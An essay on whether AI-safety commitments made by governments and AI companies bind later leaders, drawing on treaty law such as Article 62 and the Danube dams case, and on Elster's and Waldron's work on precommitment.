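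Any agreement reached in the private conversation probably doesn't bind either state under the standard of the *Nuclear Tests* case. In that case, President Giscard d'Estaing announced France's decision himself and said which tests would stop. Here, a finance minister described the conversation on television. Because there is no text to consult, the next US president could reasonably ask what exactly Trump had agreed to.

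Xi took part in both meetings, so the Chinese leader who made the Lima commitment is still in office and can be asked about it. The American leadership has changed once since then. The main evidence that the commitment survived this change is that the two governments reached a similar conclusion two years later.

### The dialogue and the accord

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. Two years later, South China Morning Post reported in *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) that Beijing had confirmed a formal dialogue between the countries on governing AI. The White House announced the new dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in a September fact sheet on Xi's state visit. The next exchange was due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes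 that the fact sheet does not define an incident. A later government could therefore leave a serious accident unreported and argue that it had never agreed to report that kind.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, immediately set a limit for the American side, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described more specific aims, such as sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct line for serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate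 them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

So far this is only a commitment to keep talking, and no new government has had to decide whether to honour it. Either side can easily end it by no longer sending delegates. But if the incident channel starts to work, officials on both sides will come to rely on it, and a new president who closed it would have to justify giving up information about the other side's accidents.

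The White House Accord is weaker still as a commitment by the government. Trump called it "almost like a constitution", Hindustan Times reports. A constitution constrains later governments because they can't easily amend it. The accord's audits and board committees are duties for the companies, so a later president wouldn't even have to revoke it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the text IANS quotes, the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress did so, the steps would bind the companies until a later Congress repealed them. Even without a law, the companies' own commitment would outlast Trump's presidency, because they addressed it to their customers and the public.

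### Elections and the power to promise

Trump won the 2024 election on a Republican platform that promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Anyone who thinks he should have kept the order has to explain why one president's order should outweigh the result of the next election. This objection doesn't depend on Jefferson's distant generations, because many of the same people voted in 2020 and 2024, and some of them had changed their minds. If a government could prevent its opponents from changing its AI policy, it would have a reason to do so just before it lost power.

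The usual reply is that a state that can't bind itself can't get much from others. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that companies have a legal right to be sued. Without it, nobody would lend to them or sign contracts with them. When Biden's negotiators tried to revive the nuclear deal with Iran in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again under the next president, which Biden couldn't give. The talks failed for several reasons, but his successors' freedom to leave had made his promise worth less to Iran.

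A rule that freed every new government from its predecessors' promises would also hurt voters. Suppose they elect a president because she promises to get China to slow its most dangerous AI projects. China will want something in return, and the obvious offer is that American companies will slow down too. If China expects the next president to cancel the deal, it will concede little in exchange, and the president they elected will be unable to do what they elected her to do.

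The objection and the reply apply best to different commitments. The objection is decisive for Biden's order, which made no promise to a foreign government. Trump had to follow the law and deal fairly with people who had relied on the order, but he didn't owe it to Biden or any other government to keep the order in place. The statements with Xi concern a danger that neither country can remove alone, and each depends on what the other expects. The reply is much stronger here, though it supports only a commitment that the other side has some reason to rely on.

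Treaties usually let a state leave if it gives notice, which gives voters some freedom to change course and the other parties some time to adjust. But if a country that had paused its largest AI projects needed a year to restart them, three months' notice would leave it nine months behind a partner that had quietly prepared to leave. An AI treaty would have to base the notice period on how long the other parties need to catch up, and would need inspections to make sure that nobody started early.

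How far a commitment can fairly bind the next government also depends on how it was made. A US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which almost always include some of the president's opponents, so a new president from the other party inherits something her own side helped to approve. It is harder to argue that she must respect an unwritten understanding that her predecessor reached in a private meeting and no legislature saw. Other governments know this too. Iran had read the senators' letter before it agreed to the deal, which weakens its complaint against the United States, but it still had a complaint because it had kept its side.

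A government that drops a political commitment should therefore at least say so and give the other side time to respond. Voters remain free to change policy, and they can judge a change only if they know about it. A foreign government that hears of the change early is also less likely to keep observing limits that its rival has abandoned. The United States did this when it left the Iran deal, but not when it stopped pursuing the Bletchley agenda in the form it had agreed.

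A president who wants China to believe that an American limit on AI will still hold after January 2029 will need more than a statement at a summit. She would have to take the limit to Congress, accept changes her opponents demanded, and probably settle for a weaker limit than she could have announced alone.

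## When an inherited commitment may be changed or dropped

No promise is binding in all circumstances, not even a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate approved. Someone who inherits a promise inherits its exceptions as well as its obligations. Any reason grave enough to have excused Huang from hiring an auditor can also excuse Kress. But she has no excuse that he lacked, so she can't drop the audit merely because the accord was his idea.

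### Five grounds for not keeping a promise

People who drop a commitment often say that it "no longer applies", which can mean several things. The table illustrates them with the laboratory that promised to give a testing institute thirty days with every new model before release.

| Ground | Example | What the laboratory still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Release: the promisee gives up its claim | The institute agrees to do without the next model | Nothing to the institute for that model; perhaps a warning to others who counted on the test |
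| Expiry: the promise ends on its own terms | The promise covered models released before 2028 | Whatever fell due before then |
| Impossibility: nobody can perform the promise | The institute has closed | Nothing for as long as it stays closed |
| Changed circumstances: the conditions on which the promise rested have fundamentally altered | Models now change every day, so there is no finished version to hand over | Notice, reasons and a fair settlement of what the institute has spent |
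| Being outweighed: the promise holds, but something else matters more | Criminals are attacking hospitals through a flaw that the new model fixes | As much of the promise as the emergency allows, with an explanation and repair |

A duty that something outweighs still exists. Once the hospitals are safe, the institute is entitled to its thirty days with the next model.

Lawyers define impossibility narrowly. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text on which states based the Vienna Convention, gives the examples of an island that sinks, a river that dries up and a dam that is destroyed. If the obstacle is temporary, a state may suspend the treaty but not end it. A state can't plead impossibility if its own breach created the obstacle.

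Companies use the word "impossible" more freely. Anthropic suggested that some of its later safeguards were impossible for a single company, but its old policy required a pause in that case, and pausing was possible, though very expensive.

### The test in Article 62

The older name for changed circumstances is *rebus sic stantibus*, "while things stand thus". Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, in the text published by the United Nations, forbids a state to leave a treaty on this ground unless it meets every condition. The International Law Commission counted five:

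1. The circumstances that changed existed when the states made the treaty.
2. The change is fundamental.
3. The parties did not foresee it.
4. The old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
5. The change radically transforms what the parties still have to do.

Even then, a state can't use the rule to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary. It also can't rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty or of another international obligation owed to another party to the treaty.

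Hungary failed this test in a case about dams on the Danube. In 1977 the communist governments of Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build the dams together. Hungary stopped work in 1989, largely over fears for the environment, and in 1992 announced that it was ending the treaty, arguing that politics, economics and environmental knowledge had all changed. The International Court of Justice (1997) held that the political system of 1977 had not been an essential basis of an agreement about energy and shipping. It also held that new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had provisions for taking it into account. The court found the treaty still in force between Hungary and Slovakia, although by then communism had fallen and Czechoslovakia had split in two.

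The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as well-established customary law that states may use only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission found that national courts before 1966 had often accepted the principle but always found a reason not to apply it.

The Commission kept the rule on changed circumstances mainly to give states leverage in negotiations. A state with an outdated obligation and a partner unwilling to revise it might otherwise simply break the treaty, but the threat of a lawful exit could bring the partner to negotiate. The Commission expected few such cases because most modern treaties are short-term or let a party leave on notice. Most safety frameworks also include a procedure for changing them, so a company that invokes changed circumstances should first explain why it couldn't use that procedure.

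### Waldron on old treaties

Waldron's argument about supersession left open whether a treaty could protect a claim that changed circumstances would otherwise end. *The Half-Life of Treaties* (Waldron, 2006) takes up that question for the Treaty of Waitangi, which Maori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. Waldron offers a thought experiment and doesn't urge New Zealand to repudiate the treaty.

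He is most interested in political changes. Many Maori now live in cities and no longer look to their tribes for welfare or protection. The state has also taken responsibility for so much of national life that the authority guaranteed to chiefs in 1840 may now mean little, or something quite different. He compares this with the legal privileges that foreigners once had in Turkey under treaties going back to 1535. Turkey argued that these privileges were incompatible with a modern state, and in 1923 the Western powers agreed to give them up.

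The obvious objection is that the Crown brought about much of the change itself, partly by breaking its promises to Maori. Waldron calls the rule against relying on one's own breach a "clean hands" provision, and he warns against reading it too broadly. East Germany helped end the Cold War by changing its own attitudes, yet it would have been absurd to hold it to the Warsaw Pact in 1990. He also criticises the Commission for holding that a change of government policy could never count as a change of circumstances, but its commentary attributes that view only to some members. Others thought a radical change of political alignment might end an alliance, and the Commission left the point open.

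Nobody challenged East Germany's departure from the Warsaw Pact, so it is a poor guide to whether the Crown may drop the Treaty of Waitangi. Many Maori still insist on the treaty, and if the Crown argued that circumstances had changed, it would be relying on a loss of tribal authority that its own breaches had hastened. Bennett and Roughan (2006), in *Rebus Sic Stantibus and the Treaty of Waitangi?*, reply that Waldron misreads what international law offers here. They look for guidance partly in *tikanga Maori*, Maori customary law and values. This seems right, since one party shouldn't decide by its own standards alone that a shared promise is out of date.

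Waldron also doubts the gentler option of reinterpreting old promises so that they give fair results today. Anyone who does this must already know what is fair, so the promise no longer guides anyone. A chief executive who claims to be keeping "the spirit" of a safety commitment may be doing the same thing.

### Whether competition is a changed circumstance

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment was that rivals would not pause. Article 62 doesn't apply to companies, but its conditions are useful for examining that reason.

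Anthropic had foreseen competition, since it wrote both the 2023 emergency exception and the 2024 competitor clause with reckless rivals in mind. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, says the company misjudged how favourable conditions would be for policy and coordination. That means it underestimated a problem it already knew about. Hungary lost in court on a similar point, though how much worse the problem became may matter more morally than it did legally.

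It is also doubtful that the commitment depended on others joining in. Mowshowitz describes the argument that Anthropic went first to get rivals to follow, that none did, and that it should therefore admit defeat. He answers that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic came close to saying the opposite when it denied that rivals' dangerous models would excuse its own.

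Anthropic's best argument is that its duty to pause has grown substantially. Karnofsky thought the strictest safeguards might require a pause of several years, which would be very different from a pause of a few weeks. But the 2023 policy set no maximum length, and the company had committed to arranging its finances so that it could afford to stop.

Whether Anthropic's part in causing the pressure counts against it depends on how wide the bar is. Under Article 62, only a change that results from a breach counts, and building strong models did not break the policy. Some people say that Anthropic employees assured them the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom reports hearing this in 2022, though Mowshowitz concedes that the company may never have strictly promised it. If it did, even the narrow bar might apply. The International Court of Justice used a wider test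 for a different plea, necessity. It held that Hungary could not have relied on an emergency that it had "helped, by act or omission to bring" about. Every leading developer would have trouble with that test, because each one's models put pressure on the others. So would a new chief executive, since she speaks for the company that released the earlier models.

A more basic problem with this plea is that a commitment to pause matters only when a company would rather continue, and rivals are usually the reason it would. A company therefore can't use pressure from rivals as an excuse to drop the commitment, because that is the situation the commitment was made for.

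Competition therefore doesn't make the pause commitment lapse, but it might still outweigh the commitment. If a careful company's pause would leave AI development to reckless companies and make a catastrophe more likely, the careful company may have good reason to continue. It has to show that this outcome is probable, and it still owes something to the people it made the promise to.

### What remains owed after a justified breach

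A successor that wants to change or drop a commitment owes notice before the commitment falls due. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to leave a treaty because of changed circumstances must tell the other parties what it plans to do and why. Except in cases of special urgency, they then have at least three months to object. California's law, by contrast, lets a company publish its reasons up to thirty days after it changes its framework. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the old commitment. He thinks this shows more integrity than quietly changing it just before a release.

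A company or government that changes or drops an inherited commitment should give reasons specific enough for outsiders to check. Citing "competition" is too vague, but a company could say which rival had released what, which safeguards were missing, and how long its own pause would have lasted.

The next step is repair for people who relied on the commitment. When a treaty ends, states keep the rights they have already acquired under it, but the International Law Commission made clear that this rule does not cover the interests of individuals. The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investors through a sunset clause, which covers their existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves. A laboratory could write a more modest protection for its staff, for example by letting anyone who joined under a safety policy keep unvested shares if they resign within a year of the company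 weakening it.

Paying compensation does not justify a breach, however. Hungary said it was willing to compensate Czechoslovakia, but the International Court of Justice still held that Hungary had no right to abandon the dams.

A company should also find a substitute that serves the same purpose. Anthropic's old competitor clause would have required it to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to press for regulation. Version 3.0 offers Risk Reports instead. These could warn the public about a dangerous model, but a pause would have kept the company from building it, so the reports replace only part of the old commitment.

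The Danube case shows why a promisor shouldn't choose the substitute alone. After Hungary stopped work, Czechoslovakia built a similar scheme on its own territory and diverted 80 to 90% of the river into it. Slovakia later defended this as the closest possible approximation to the treaty. The Court disagreed, even though Hungary had broken the treaty first, because Hungary had agreed to a dam that the two countries would run jointly, and Czechoslovakia controlled this one and ran it for its own benefit. Similarly, a laboratory that replaces an institute's tests with identical tests by its own staff takes control of the testing away from the institute.

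### Right to drop it, and still answerable

Habryka can consistently think that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy and that it should still answer for doing so, because the fault may lie in having made the promise. Someone who promises the last seat in his car to two friends has to disappoint one of them. Even if he chooses correctly between them, he is at fault for having promised the seat twice.

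Karnofsky did not make the original commitment, so he answers personally only for how he helped to replace it. The company answers for both making and replacing it, which in practice mostly means that people will trust its next commitment less. Bowman says Anthropic is trying to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage. Habryka replies that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with different ones.

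If critics punished companies as severely for dropping a commitment openly as for dropping it secretly, companies would have little reason to be open. Mowshowitz allows that the penalty for breaking a promise depends on the circumstances. It should be lighter for a company that gave early notice and repaired the damage, but there should still be a penalty, or companies would make promises they expected to break.

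### Tying a successor to the mast

*Ulysses Revisited*, the first part of a 2000 book by the political theorist Jon Elster, examines why people sometimes prefer to have fewer options. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. People may bind themselves because they expect to be carried away by passion or impatience, or because they want others to believe them. A laboratory's leaders might likewise adopt a strict rule while they are calm because they expect to be tempted to relax it when their model is finished and a rival's launch is a week away.

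In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who told them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. This is easy in the story because everyone knows what the Sirens' song does to sailors. But when a chief executive wants to loosen a rule, the employees of an AI company have to decide whether the executive has given in to temptation or learned something that justifies the change.

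In the second part of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster explains why he came to doubt that a constitution is a way for a society to bind itself, as many writers had described it. Those who write a constitution often want to bind other people, such as their opponents or a future majority, and a society has nobody outside it to enforce its rules. Courts, regulators and promisees can hold a company to a rule, but the people who make a company's commitments may also be binding others. Huang resigned about six weeks after he signed the White House accord, so almost all of its burden will fall on somebody else.

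*Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, rejects the assumption that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. That may be right, but a rule imposed on someone else needs a different defence from one that is self-imposed. Although Ulysses can be expected to thank his crew afterward for tying him up, Kress may never thank Huang, so the case for binding her has to rest on the interests of the people the accord protects.

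Elster quotes Spinoza's example of the Persian kings, who could not repeal their own laws, but the story in the Book of Daniel shows that an unbreakable rule gives great power to whoever drafts it. Officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade the king to sign a decree, and when the king sees what they have done, he can't save Daniel from the lions' den.

Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) raises a further objection by contrasting two cases. A man who gives a friend his car keys before drinking is guarding against a clear impairment of his judgement. A woman who, after long doubt, settles on a religious faith asks a friend to lock away her theology books, but months later she has new doubts and wants them back. If the friend refuses, he is siding with one of her views against another, though her judgement was unimpaired both times. Waldron thinks most constitutional disputes about rights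 resemble the woman's case, because reasonable people continue to disagree about them.

Both kinds of change happen at AI companies. A manager who drops a test to meet a launch date is more like the drinker, while someone who concludes that a lone pause would do no good may just have changed his mind. The manager will usually claim to have changed his mind too, so it helps to ask whether people with nothing to gain have reached the same conclusion. Even Habryka and Mowshowitz did not want Anthropic to pause just to keep its word, which suggests that temptation was not the only reason for the company's change.

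### Expiry dates, procedures and outside consent

John Stuart Mill thought nations should make treaties only for limited periods, because they can't rightfully bind themselves further ahead than they can foresee. For AI, that may be only a year or two. An expiry date lets each new set of leaders decide whether to renew a commitment without arguing over whether circumstances have changed. But a company could sign a two-year pledge expecting to build its first dangerous model just after the pledge expired. A better arrangement, used in many treaties, is a term that renews automatically unless someone gives notice before it ends.

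A fixed amendment procedure keeps the commitment in force and makes it slow to change. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A company could require two board votes six months apart before it loosened a safeguard, so that the board could not weaken a rule in time for a model that was ready to launch. The drawback is that a bad rule also lasts another six months. Companies can reduce this problem by letting changes that tighten a safeguard take effect at once. However, the same few people may cast both of a company's votes, whereas Sweden's election can change who sits in parliament.

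Outside consent is the strongest of these constraints, because it stops the company from deciding by itself whether it may drop a commitment. OpenAI's agreement with California works this way, since neither side can end it alone. But the outsider may be slow, want something in return, or refuse for bad reasons. In 1870 Russia renounced the limits on its navy in the Black Sea that it had accepted after the Crimean War. According to Waldron, the powers met in London, declared that no state may free itself from a treaty on its own, and then gave Russia more or less what it wanted. A company should therefore seek consent from someone who shares the public's interest in the safeguard, and name an arbitrator in case the two can't agree.

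These constraints suit different promises. The choice of a test for biological knowledge will soon be out of date, so it should expire. A rule on protecting model weights should last longer but change as security improves, so it needs a slow procedure for amending it. A ban on releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic is a good candidate for outside consent, because the people it protects would lose most if the company misjudged its reasons for changing the ban.

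Each arrangement also needs a provision for emergencies, and suspending a commitment is safer than ending it. Under the Vienna Convention, states that have suspended a treaty must not obstruct its resumption. If the laboratory uses a suspension clause to release its fix for the hospitals at once, the thirty-day rule applies again to the next model. A chief executive who wants to end the rule permanently must then use the ordinary procedure after the emergency has passed.
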